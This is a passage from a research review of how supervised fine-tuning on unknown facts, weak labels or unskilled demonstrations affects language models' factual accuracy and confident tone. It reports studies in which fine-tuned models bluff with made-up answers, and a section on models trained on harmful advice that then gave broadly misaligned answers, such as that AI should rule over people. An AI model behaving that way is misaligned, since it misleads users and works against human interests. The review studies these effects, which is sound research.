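Self-distillation cut the fall in accuracy on held-out facts to about 2 points from the peak, with almost no loss of new knowledge. Four ways of restricting changes to the model's weights did much worse, leaving that accuracy between 80% and 83%. Penalising shifts among only the frozen copy's 76 most probable words worked about as well as penalising all shifts, while penalising shifts among 76 random words did not help. This supports the interference explanation, under which plausible answers such as Italy and Greece should compete with each other.

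Training only the attention layers gave less protection in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. The researchers had to train just one component of those layers to get the same protection.

They also tried both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions whose answers an OpenAI model wrote. Its facts are mostly woven into longer answers, as they would be in a contractor's demonstration. To measure the quality of the answers, another model compared them with reference answers on 200 instructions:

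| Model | Share of answers preferred to the reference | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39% | 82.0% |
| Standard SFT | 51% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47% | 86.0% |

Standard SFT did modest damage. Accuracy rose to 86.9% after three passes, then fell to 79.5% after five, 2.6 points below the base model, or about six of the 229 test questions. Stopping after three passes would have avoided any loss on this test. The remedies matter more when training is long or the data contain many new facts. The difference in preference between standard SFT and self-distillation is within the normal variation between runs.

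### Damage to known facts and bluffing about unknown ones

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that interference, rather than a learned habit of making up answers, is a main cause of the false answers. They count only errors on questions that the model used to answer correctly. This measures damage to stored facts well, but a habit of making up answers would show mainly on questions that the model could never answer.

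A model could learn to bluff without losing any known fact. In an invented example, a model declines to answer 60 out of 100 questions about obscure towns before fine-tuning, but names a country for every one afterwards. If it still places Milan in Italy, the measure records no harm, although the model may now make up to 60 more false statements.

The comparison between training sets wouldn't reveal such a habit either, because all the models could have learned to answer everything. Every training question came with an answer, whether the place had a real name, a city-like name or an identifier, and no example showed the model abstaining.

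"Loc_fcfb46ee" also looks so unlike a town that a model could learn to guess about identifiers and still rely on its stored knowledge for real places. Kang and colleagues' models similarly fell back on guesses only for unfamiliar questions. The small effect of identifiers is therefore evidence against a guessing habit that overrides known facts, but it is little evidence against one that applies only when the model has no answer.

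Neither remedy was designed to prevent bluffing. The model with trainable attention layers got only 1% of the new facts right, and since its training included no abstentions, it presumably gave wrong answers to nearly all the other questions. Self-distillation keeps the model close to a copy that had also been trained only on questions with answers. A direct test would be to ask the model about real towns that the base model does not know, allow it to decline, and compare how often it bluffs after each kind of training.

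Some overconfidence may arise before fine-tuning. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models on an artificial fact-recall task and found that, before any fine-tuning, the models were already overconfident about people they had never seen. A demonstrator need not have taught the models this overconfidence, just as with the falsehoods that Kalai and colleagues trace to pretraining.

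### Ignoring the name in the question

One form of the learned-habit explanation does predict damage to known facts. When asked for a person's occupation, a model might ignore the name and give a common answer, such as "actor". Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, argue that training on little-known facts encourages this shortcut, because the name does little to help the model find the answer. Training on well-known facts encourages the model to use the name.

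They prove this for a very simple network with one attention layer. The network can give a wrong answer when its attention to the name falls to $c/S$ or below, where $S$ is how strongly it has stored the fact and $c$ is a constant. This threshold is higher for weakly stored facts, so they are the easiest to suppress, though they remain in the network. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on the better-known half of a set of questions beat fine-tuning them on the other half by 4% to 7% on three tests, although all the training answers were correct.

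Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured attention directly in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university, and used further pretraining to teach a small Qwen model the facts about 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about the four attributes. When all the training questions about one attribute concerned people the model had not been taught about, its accuracy on that attribute for known people fell by about half or more. For birth years, it fell from 55% to 25%.

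Replacing every known example of an attribute was particularly harmful, and without known examples, even a few unknown ones were severely harmful. Part of this effect may come from the model's lack of practice at retrieving that attribute rather than from damage. But accuracy on real facts from Wikidata also fell, from 20% to between 14% and 18%, which lack of practice with one attribute does not easily explain.

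The model's attention to the names fell along with its accuracy. When Dang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to its original state, accuracy fell much less. This suggests that the change in attention caused part of the drop. The penalty also lowered accuracy by 3.7% in a model trained only on known facts, because such training normally increases attention to the names.

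The researchers also tested what makes the damage spread from one task to another. They trained the model on questions about unknown people and then asked differently worded questions about known people:

| Test question, compared with the training question | Share of words in common | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Identical form | 1.00 | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 0.97 | 18.8% |
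| Similar wording, different meaning | 0.89 | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 0.62 | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 0.52 | 5.9% |

Wording mattered much more than meaning. For example, asking whether a birth year is even and asking whether it is odd mean different things but use almost the same words. Kaplan and colleagues call the overlap between their invented and real places semantic, but "Bergadena" resembles a real city only through the pieces of its name, so their results might also reflect shared wording.

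The two sets of experiments are harder to reconcile on another point. Kaplan and colleagues used the same wording for questions about identifiers and questions about real places. If shared wording were enough to spread the damage, a million identifiers should have caused a lot of it. A likely reason they did not is that the training set also contained known facts, which would have kept the model's attention on the names.

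Zucchet and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on facts about new people quickly damaged old facts. Attention stayed stable in their models, so they attribute the damage to the memories in the feed-forward layers. Kaplan and colleagues' freezing experiment gives this some support, because training only the feed-forward layers did as much damage as training the whole network. However, changing the feed-forward layers can indirectly affect what the attention layers do. Weakened attention to names could still be a major cause when almost all the training facts are new to the model.

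Fine-tuning may also do damage when the facts are known. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) trained five models on facts they had mastered to different degrees. Accuracy peaked with 240 training examples and often fell significantly with more, even when the models already knew the facts well. This conflicts with Kaplan and colleagues' stable results for known facts. The amount of training could explain part of the conflict. In Dang and colleagues' experiments with further pretraining, cutting the batch size from 16 examples to 1, which meant many more updates, lowered accuracy on birth years from 66% to 42% even with known facts, and from 56% to 2% with unknown ones.

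### Lost facts and unrecalled facts

A model that gets Milan wrong after fine-tuning may have lost the fact or may just be failing to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) studied this distinction in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, testing 13 released models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it in the original article. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered four questions about it correctly, two in each direction. Questions in opposite directions might be "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

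The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited ones, but it could recall only 63% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 85% of the popular ones. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly. Reasoning helped much less with facts they had not stored, so lucky guesses probably do not explain most of the recovery.

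Calderon and colleagues did not compare models before and after fine-tuning, so their results do not show that SFT causes these failures. Kaplan and colleagues accept that interference might damage a model's access to facts without erasing them.

Dang and colleagues provide more direct evidence by testing a remedy, in which they trained a model on unknown people and finished with a small batch of questions about known people. When these questions made up a fifth of the training data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known people. Mixing the same questions in throughout training worked less well. The final batch and the test covered different people, so the batch could not have retaught the test facts, and the model must still have stored many of them. However, the models trained for only three passes by default, and longer training might erase more facts.

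Facts labelled "unknown" may include some that a model has stored but cannot retrieve, because Gekhman and colleagues, like Becker and colleagues, tested what a model knows by asking it questions. A demonstration that states such a fact might teach the model to retrieve it rather than to assert something without a basis. Becker and colleagues' base model may have stored some of the OpenAssistant claims it appeared not to know, though probably fewer than a frontier model would have, because small models store much less. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, had failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the largest, with 27 billion.

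## Experiments that train models on wrong or unskilled demonstrations

The most direct experiment would give the same prompts to specialists and laypeople, fine-tune one copy of a model on each set of answers, and compare the results. Apparently nobody has published one. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) comes fairly close with a classification task about opioid use disorder, in which novices labelled the training texts and experts labelled the test texts. A T5 model with 11 billion parameters agreed with the experts on 71% of the test texts, or 77% when the researchers added explanations. Always choosing the most common category would have given 35%. But all the training labels came from novices, so nobody knows how much better the model would have done with expert labels.

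Other researchers have used stand-ins for the unskilled writer, such as the student in a tutoring conversation, a weaker model, a mediocre chess player or a simulated annotator with a fixed error rate.

### Copying a student's mistakes

Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk (2024), in *Regressive Side Effects of Training Language Models to Mimic Student Misconceptions*, wanted a model that could play the part of a student. They fine-tuned Vicuna, a chatbot built on Meta's Llama, on 648 conversations about college biology. One version learned to write the student's replies, which often contain misconceptions, and a control version learned to write the tutor's. The researchers then tested both on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common human falsehoods. These are the scores on the version that allows several correct answers:

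| Training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original Vicuna | 50.4% | 50.9% |
| The tutor's replies | 52.4% | 52.2% |
| The student's replies | 36.1% | 33.9% |
| The student's replies, with markers | 44.7% | 41.5% |

Few of these questions concern biology, so the damage spread well beyond the training subject. The smaller model's score on ARC, a set of school science questions, also fell from 53% to 41%. Training on the tutor's replies from the same conversations did no such harm on TruthfulQA, so the subject and the conversational format probably didn't cause the drop on that test.

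The last row of the table suggests that the model learned to answer like a confused student rather than losing its knowledge. For that version, Sonkar and colleagues placed a special marker before and after every student reply in the training data. This prevented about 60% of the smaller model's loss on TruthfulQA and about 40% of its loss on ARC. The markers should not have helped this much if training had simply erased the knowledge. Developers could mark contractors' answers in the same way if they knew which ones to mark. GlobalLogic's rule that raters must note when a subject is outside their field would supply that information.

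The student version learned to write only the student's replies, whereas a contractor who knows nothing about vincristine may write good answers about cooking. The student's replies also differ from ordinary answers in ways other than accuracy; for example, they are part of a lesson. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues avoided this second problem in later experiments by varying how wrong the answers were, and they also found damage on unrelated questions.

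### Learning from a weaker model

A model that already knows more than its demonstrator might ignore the demonstrator's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model as the demonstrator. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do.

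They measured how much of the gap between the small model and the large model's best performance the student recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{teacher}}$$

In one of their side experiments, on recognising images, the teacher was right 56.6% of the time. The student reached 64.2% with the teacher's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, so it recovered 7.6 of 18.3 points, or 42%. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would recover nothing. The main experiments used three kinds of task:

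| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Close to 0 with the smallest teachers, but sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
| Predicting which of two chatbot answers a rater prefers | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

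The students nearly always outperformed their teachers. Burns and colleagues suggest that a weak teacher's labels only need to bring out what the strong model already knows about the task. A knowledgeable model might likewise learn to answer medical questions from enough roughly correct answers about drugs, and could then name the right side effect of vincristine even though the contractor had named the wrong one. The poor result on raters' preferences is less encouraging, because that task is the closest of the three to judging what makes a good chatbot answer.

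The students copied some of their teachers' mistakes. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, which can't happen unless some of the agreement is on wrong answers. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy rose early in training and then fell, sometimes before the student had seen all the examples once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives theoretical bounds that also imply that too much training makes the student fit the teacher's errors, and that the teacher needs to be well calibrated as well as accurate.

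Burns and colleagues also tried a remedy that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the student typically recovered nearly 80% of the gap on the language tasks, up from about 25% without the remedy. The remedy depends on the student usually being right when it disagrees with the teacher. If the student has not learned a fact, the remedy could make it more confident in a wrong guess.

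How much a student model copies its teacher's mistakes depends on the kind of mistake as well as the number. In a simplified experiment on science questions, Burns and colleagues compared teachers with the same accuracy. One teacher made mistakes because it used only part of the information available to the student. The student could therefore predict these mistakes exactly, learned to do so, and ended up little better than the teacher. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random, the student was much more accurate than its labels. When the labels contained both kinds of mistake, the student avoided most of the random ones but reproduced the predictable ones.

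They then made copying as easy as possible by adding the teacher's opinion to each question, such as "I think this is correct". The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to almost nothing. A prompt that reveals what kind of person is answering could have a similar but much weaker effect.

Later research has reduced the losses from weak labels, at least on multiple-choice questions. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to judge from a teacher model's internal activity whether its answer was right. They trained the network on one set of questions with known answers, used it on other sets, and kept only the answers it trusted most. The table gives average accuracy on five tests of general knowledge:

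| Student | Teacher | Student before fine-tuning | After a random selection of the teacher's answers | After the most trusted answers | After correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 43.1% | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

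Even the random selection did not make the students worse than they were before fine-tuning, although the OLMo teacher was wrong more than half the time. Part of the gain may come from learning the format of the tests. The training also changed only a small set of added weights, which may have limited the damage. The students did about as well with the trusted answers as with correct ones. Developers can't inspect a contractor's internal activity, so they would have to judge the contractor's reliability another way.

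Choosing an option is much simpler than writing an answer, which also has a tone. A student that chooses a different option from its teacher might still copy the teacher's way of presenting an answer.

### Mistakes that cancel out

If many demonstrators answer the same kind of question and make different mistakes, the right answer may still be the most common one. Whether the model then gives it depends partly on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much randomness the model uses in choosing its words. At temperature $\tau$, a model that has learned the probabilities $p(y)$ gives answer $y$ with probability

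$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model gives each answer as often as it expects a demonstrator to. As the temperature approaches 0, it gives the likeliest answer every time. Suppose that a model has learned what contractors write about vincristine and imitates them perfectly. It would then correctly name the nerves this often:

| What the contractors wrote | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature near 0 |
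|---|---|---|---|
| 60% nerves, the rest spread evenly over eight other organs | 60% | 95% | 100% |
| 35% nerves, the rest spread evenly over ten other organs | 35% | 74% | 100% |
| 40% nerves, 60% kidneys | 40% | 31% | 0% |

The contractors in the second row are usually wrong, but the model is always right at a low temperature. The contractors in the third row know slightly more on average, but most of them share a misconception and the model repeats it. Sriraman and colleagues' theorem on unknown noise also requires the right answer to be more common than any particular wrong one.

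Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this with chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, including only players below a certain rating. The models never saw the board or the rules, only the written moves. If every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in a given position, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 performs as well as the average of the $k$ players, so it can't beat the best of them:

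$$R(\text{imitator}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{player}_i) \leq \max_i R(\text{player}_i)$$

At a temperature of 0.001, however, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500. For the model trained on the weaker players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched a strong chess program's first choice from 23% to 30%. Its chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points on average across positions, but by more than 5 in some. Zhang and colleagues explain that a weak player may play reasonably until one serious blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

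The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in these players' moves and suggest that this left fewer scattered errors for averaging to remove. A 1,000-rated player may resemble a 1,500-rated player who makes random slips, whereas a 1,500-rated player's mistakes probably reflect things most players at that level don't understand. By analogy, averaging over laypeople's answers might bring a model up to the level of a well-informed layperson, but not an oncologist.

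Chatbot demonstrations differ from opening moves in chess because a prompt usually gets only one answer, which leaves nothing to vote on. The model would have to average over different prompts instead. An experiment by Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, suggests that it can. They simulated three annotators, one of whom was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%, and gave each of them different questions. Only about 37% of the training labels were right. These are the results for a Flan-T5 model with 780 million parameters:

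| Test | Options | Share of labels on each wrong option | Accuracy after correct labels | Accuracy after the annotators' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 2 | 63% | 78% | 26% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 4 | 21% | 72% | 61% |
| RiddleSense (riddles) | 5 | 16% | 68% | 50% |

With four or five options, the wrong labels were scattered and the right one remained the most common, so the model was far more accurate than its training labels. With two options, all the wrong labels gave the same answer, so the model learned to choose it and did much worse than random guessing, although the labels were no less accurate than in the other tests. Scattered errors can still do considerable harm, as the loss of 17 points on RiddleSense shows.

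*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) compares random errors with errors that all follow one false rule. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on math problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced the training frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%. When the errors followed the false rule, a model of the same size gave it about 49%, and models with up to 3 billion parameters also showed no preference. The model trained on random errors solved 53% of new problems, and the one trained on the false rule solved 36%.

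Models therefore favor a consistent error more strongly as it becomes more common. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% it did so in 90%. By contrast, when the training data had four different random errors for every correct solution, the model still gave the correct one 36% of the probability, well above its 20% share of the data. Krestnikov did find one kind of consistent error for which the model's preference shifted toward the correct solutions, and can't explain why. These models also had no earlier knowledge to draw on, unlike a base model whose pretraining data covered vincristine.

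Averaging does not remove a habit that most writers share, and a confident tone may be such a habit. Suppose nine in ten contractors state their answer flatly and one hedges. At a temperature near 0, a model that imitates their wording perfectly never hedges. The low temperature that removes scattered mistakes would also remove the few expressions of doubt, even on questions where the model has no information about the answer.

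### Writing inside and outside one's field

Laypeople often share misconceptions, so mistakes that differ from person to person may be the exception. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, point out that a model can still learn the truth if people who know a subject write most of the model's training text about it. A lawyer, for example, is more likely than a chemist to comment on the law.

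They tested both routes with simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about fictional people and places. In the first test, each expert believed a random mix of true and false claims. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, a fine-tuned GPT-2 model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as the experts.

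In the second test, the experts specialised. If an expert had a share $s$ of the facts in a field right, they wrote down each fact in that field with probability

$$\alpha s + (1-\alpha)$$

At $\alpha = 1$, people write about a field in proportion to how well they know it, and at $\alpha = 0$ they write everything they believe. For example, a hypothetical contractor is right about 90% of the facts in one field and 10% in another of equal size. At $\alpha = 0$, half of what they write is true. At $\alpha = 1$, they write nine times as much about the field they know better, so 82% is true.

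Abreu and colleagues varied $\alpha$ between 0.8 and 1, and accuracy rose steadily as $\alpha$ increased. With enough experts, accuracy came close to 100%, even when each expert knew only a tenth or a hundredth of the facts. However, the researchers seem to have drawn each expert's false beliefs at random, so the experiment did not include the shared misconceptions that motivated it.

Letting contractors skip questions outside their field raises $\alpha$. GlobalLogic forbade its raters to skip such questions. The same ban on people who write answers would lower $\alpha$ and add laypeople's errors on the subjects where they are most likely to give the same wrong answer. Volunteers who choose their own prompts, as at OpenAssistant, should bring $\alpha$ closer to 1, unless they overestimate what they know.

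### Wrong reasoning and bad advice

The effect of wrong content also depends on what the developer wants the model to learn. In 2025 Dacheng Li and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters on about 17,000 long worked solutions, mostly to problems in mathematics and programming. Training on solutions that ended in a wrong answer lowered accuracy by only 3.2% compared with training on correct ones. Shuffling or deleting the steps lowered it much more. The model apparently learned how to work through a problem, for instance by checking a result and trying another approach, even from failed attempts. For this purpose, a contractor's flawed proof might be almost as useful as a correct one if its steps follow a sensible order.

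Two groups found in 2025 that training a model on bad advice can change how it behaves on other subjects. Edward Turner and colleagues fine-tuned open models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. The models then gave misaligned answers to up to 40% of a set of unrelated questions, such as that AI should rule over people. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

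Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same pattern in GPT-4o after training it on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they mixed wrong advice with correct advice, broad misconduct appeared once between a quarter and three quarters of the examples were wrong, depending on the subject. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the misconduct. They also found patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to types of character, including a toxic one that became more active after the bad training. They conclude that the model had learned what sort of speaker gives such advice, which resembles the way Vicuna seems to have learned to speak as a student.

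If that is right, it matters whether the errors look malicious or merely ignorant. Both groups used advice that a language model had written to be wrong or harmful. A contractor who confuses the kidneys with the nerves, but sensibly tells the family to call the oncologist if anything seems unusual, shows little sign of malice. A quarter is also a high share for a whole training set, though not for its medical answers if laypeople wrote them all. Li and colleagues' failed solutions fit this explanation too, since they were honest attempts, whereas the deliberate mathematical errors in Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' experiments did lead to misconduct. But the two kinds of experiment differ in many other ways, and nobody seems to have compared deliberate and honest errors directly.

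### Estimating each writer's reliability

Developers usually record which contractor wrote which answer, even if they know nothing about what the contractor knew. Ghiasvand and colleagues use this record in REALM, a version of SFT that estimates each annotator's reliability during training. It treats every label as a mixture of what the model would answer and a random guess:

$$P(\text{label } y \mid \text{question } Q, \text{annotator } i) = \beta_i\, P_\theta(y \mid Q) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

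Here $P_\theta(y \mid Q)$ is the model's own probability for the label, $K$ is the number of options, and $\beta_i$ is the annotator's reliability, from 0 for pure guessing to 1 for an expert. Training adjusts the model and all the reliabilities together to maximize the probability of the observed labels.

Suppose a question about vincristine has four options, the model gives "kidneys" a probability of 0.05, and an annotator chooses it. The mixture gives this choice a probability of 0.07 if the annotator's reliability is 0.9, and 0.23 if it is 0.1. The choice is more likely at the lower reliability, so training lowers the annotator's estimated reliability, which weakens the annotator's influence. At a reliability of 0.9, the label pushes the model towards "kidneys" 64% as strongly as ordinary SFT would, and at 0.1 only 2% as strongly.

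The researchers tested the method on labels by real crowd workers, mixing the workers who agreed most with the official answers and those who agreed least. These are the results for a Flan-T5 model with 250 million parameters and one label per text:

| Task | Standard SFT | REALM | SFT on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising personal attacks on Wikipedia | 84.7% | 92.4% | 96.3% |
| Recognising toxic comments on Wikipedia | 63.7% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
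| Judging whether a film review is positive | 84.2% | 87.0% | 90.8% |
| Naming the emotion in a Reddit comment | 62.1% | 62.5% | 70.2% |

REALM recovered between a third and two thirds of the loss on the first three tasks. It made almost no difference on the last, where trained raters of similar quality had supplied the labels, so there were no unreliable annotators to discount. Choosing only the best and worst workers probably made the gains larger than they would be with an ordinary workforce.

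Ghiasvand and colleagues also compared REALM with training on the majority vote, using texts that several workers had labelled. On toxic comments, training on the majority vote gave 66.6% accuracy, ordinary SFT on all the labels gave 70.8%, and REALM gave 73.1%. Half of these workers were unreliable, so the vote sometimes discarded the only good label. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies a similar idea with weak models as annotators. Its method learns how much weight to give each one while the strong model trains.

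REALM ranked the annotators correctly in every simulation with three of them and mostly correctly in those with five or ten, but its reliability estimates were rough. For annotators who were right half the time, the estimates ranged from 0.01 to 0.82. REALM also gives each annotator a single reliability for a whole task, although an oncologist may be excellent on chemotherapy and no better than a layperson on tax law. An extension learns a separate value for each task, but someone has to sort the questions into tasks beforehand.

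A shared misconception would be harder to handle, because REALM gives more weight to annotators whose labels match the model's developing predictions. If most contractors wrote "kidneys" and the model did not already favor another answer, REALM could rate the oncologist as the unreliable one. The two-option test comes close to this situation, because most of its labels agreed on the wrong answer. REALM raised the 250-million-parameter model's accuracy there from 46% to 66%, but only when it updated the reliabilities quickly. With slow updates, accuracy stayed near 41%, because the model had learned the wrong labels before it could learn to discount them.

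REALM is hard to use on chatbot demonstrations mainly because it needs a fixed list of options. A random guess among four organs picks each one with a probability of one in four, but there is no equivalent for a paragraph of medical advice. An uninformed contractor writes a fluent paragraph that may be wrong in one place, rather than random words, so a version of REALM for written answers would need some description of what such a paragraph looks like.

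## Experiments on copying a confident tone without the knowledge

A model might copy the tone of a demonstration without learning its claims. In 2023 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, measured tone and knowledge separately, using ChatGPT's answers as the demonstrations.

### Imitating ChatGPT

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA on answers from ChatGPT. Their broad training set combined about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where users post their chats, with 27,000 answers from a published collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. They also built a narrow set of 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT generated in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia.

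About 70 crowd workers then compared ChatGPT's answers to 255 new prompts with those of models trained on the broad set, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The researchers left out coding prompts because crowd workers could not reliably judge the answers.

The factual test gave a very different picture. These are the scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT itself scored 31:

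| Training | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 17 | 20 |
| Broad set | 10 | 15 |
| Narrow set | 22 | 27 |

The broad set made the models sound like ChatGPT but lowered their scores. To measure style, Gudibande and colleagues compared LLaMA's answers with ChatGPT's after different amounts of training, and had GPT-4 judge whether the tone was authoritative. The last column shows how ChatGPT did when it answered the same prompts a second time:

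| Measure | Base model | 20 million tokens | 80 million | 150 million | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Gives a list where ChatGPT did | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary where ChatGPT did | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |

Models learned the tone completely from the smallest amount of data in the table. More data brought the layout closer to ChatGPT's, but the crowd workers' ratings soon levelled off, and scores on tests of facts, coding and general knowledge stayed flat or fell. A larger base model improved both the ratings and the scores.

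In one example, a user asked how actor-critic methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms, improve on an older algorithm called REINFORCE. Like ChatGPT, the imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary. But it wrongly stated that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when standard REINFORCE has no critic. Gudibande and colleagues did not report tone separately for right and wrong answers, but a figure of 98% leaves little room for a difference. If half of a model's answers were wrong and 98% of all its answers sounded authoritative, at least 96% of the wrong answers would sound authoritative.

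The fall on Natural Questions is weaker evidence of lost knowledge than it seems, because the test requires an exact match with a reference answer, and a model trained on conversations may put the right name inside a sentence. The researchers suspect that conversational training data conflicts with the format of the tests. The gain from the narrow set may also come partly from practice with the format. Neither score measures how often a model bluffed, because the test gives no credit for abstaining.

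### What ChatGPT can stand in for

ChatGPT is a fair stand-in for the demonstrator in Gao's argument, who knows more than the model being trained. It had stored many facts that LLaMA had not, so its confident tone suited its own answers better than LLaMA's. As Gao predicted, LLaMA copied the tone without acquiring the knowledge behind it.

However, the experiment doesn't show whether the gap in knowledge mattered, because it had no second training set limited to facts that LLaMA could already state correctly. Almost all of ChatGPT's answers sounded authoritative, so LLaMA would probably have picked up the same tone from that set too. The result does show that tone is much easier to learn than facts.

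ChatGPT is a poor stand-in for a contractor who has never heard of vincristine. It was right more often than the model that imitated it, whereas the contractor may well be less accurate than the model being trained. It also wrote in the same polished manner on every subject, while a contractor who doesn't know the subject might write two vague lines or refer the family to the oncologist. ChatGPT's tone also came partly from preference training, so LLaMA may have learned through SFT a manner that raters had rewarded in another model. The same could happen wherever developers use chatbots to write demonstrations.

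### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Chunting Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training, such as SFT, teaches it which style and format to use with users. If this were strictly true, the contractor's sentence about the kidneys could barely harm the model's knowledge of vincristine, but the model could adopt the sentence's tone on every subject.

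To test the hypothesis, the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 demonstrations. They took 750 from online forums and the how-to site wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection. The prompts were varied, but the answers all followed the style of a helpful assistant. On 300 new prompts, crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other chatbots:

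| Compared with | LIMA's answer preferred or judged equal |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude | 46% |
| Bard | 58% |
| DaVinci003, an OpenAI model with preference training | 65% |

LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 demonstrations. The researchers themselves examined 50 of LIMA's answers, rated half of them excellent, and found that 88% met the prompt's requirements.

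These results show that a thousand good examples can turn a strong base model into a usable chatbot. They are weaker evidence about what the model knows, because they measure almost only crowd workers' preferences. Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models also pleased crowd workers, and Hosking and colleagues found that raters overlook errors in assertive answers.

Later critics have also questioned the hypothesis itself. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that it does not exactly define terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Its supporters also rely on quite different kinds of evidence: that few examples suffice, that few parameters need to change, or that a good prompt alone is enough. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that such studies show that superficial methods work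 to some degree but do not measure how much of alignment is superficial.

There is also direct evidence against the strong form. Lambert notes in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that preference training made Tülu 3 better at mathematics, coding and following instructions, as well as chattier. In SFT, Gekhman and colleagues' models learned every unknown fact in their training sets if training went on long enough, but lost known facts in the process. These results all fit a weaker version, which is that SFT can change what a model knows but changes how it talks much sooner. A contractor's tone is therefore more likely to reach users than any one of the contractor's facts.

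### How rarely chatbots express doubt

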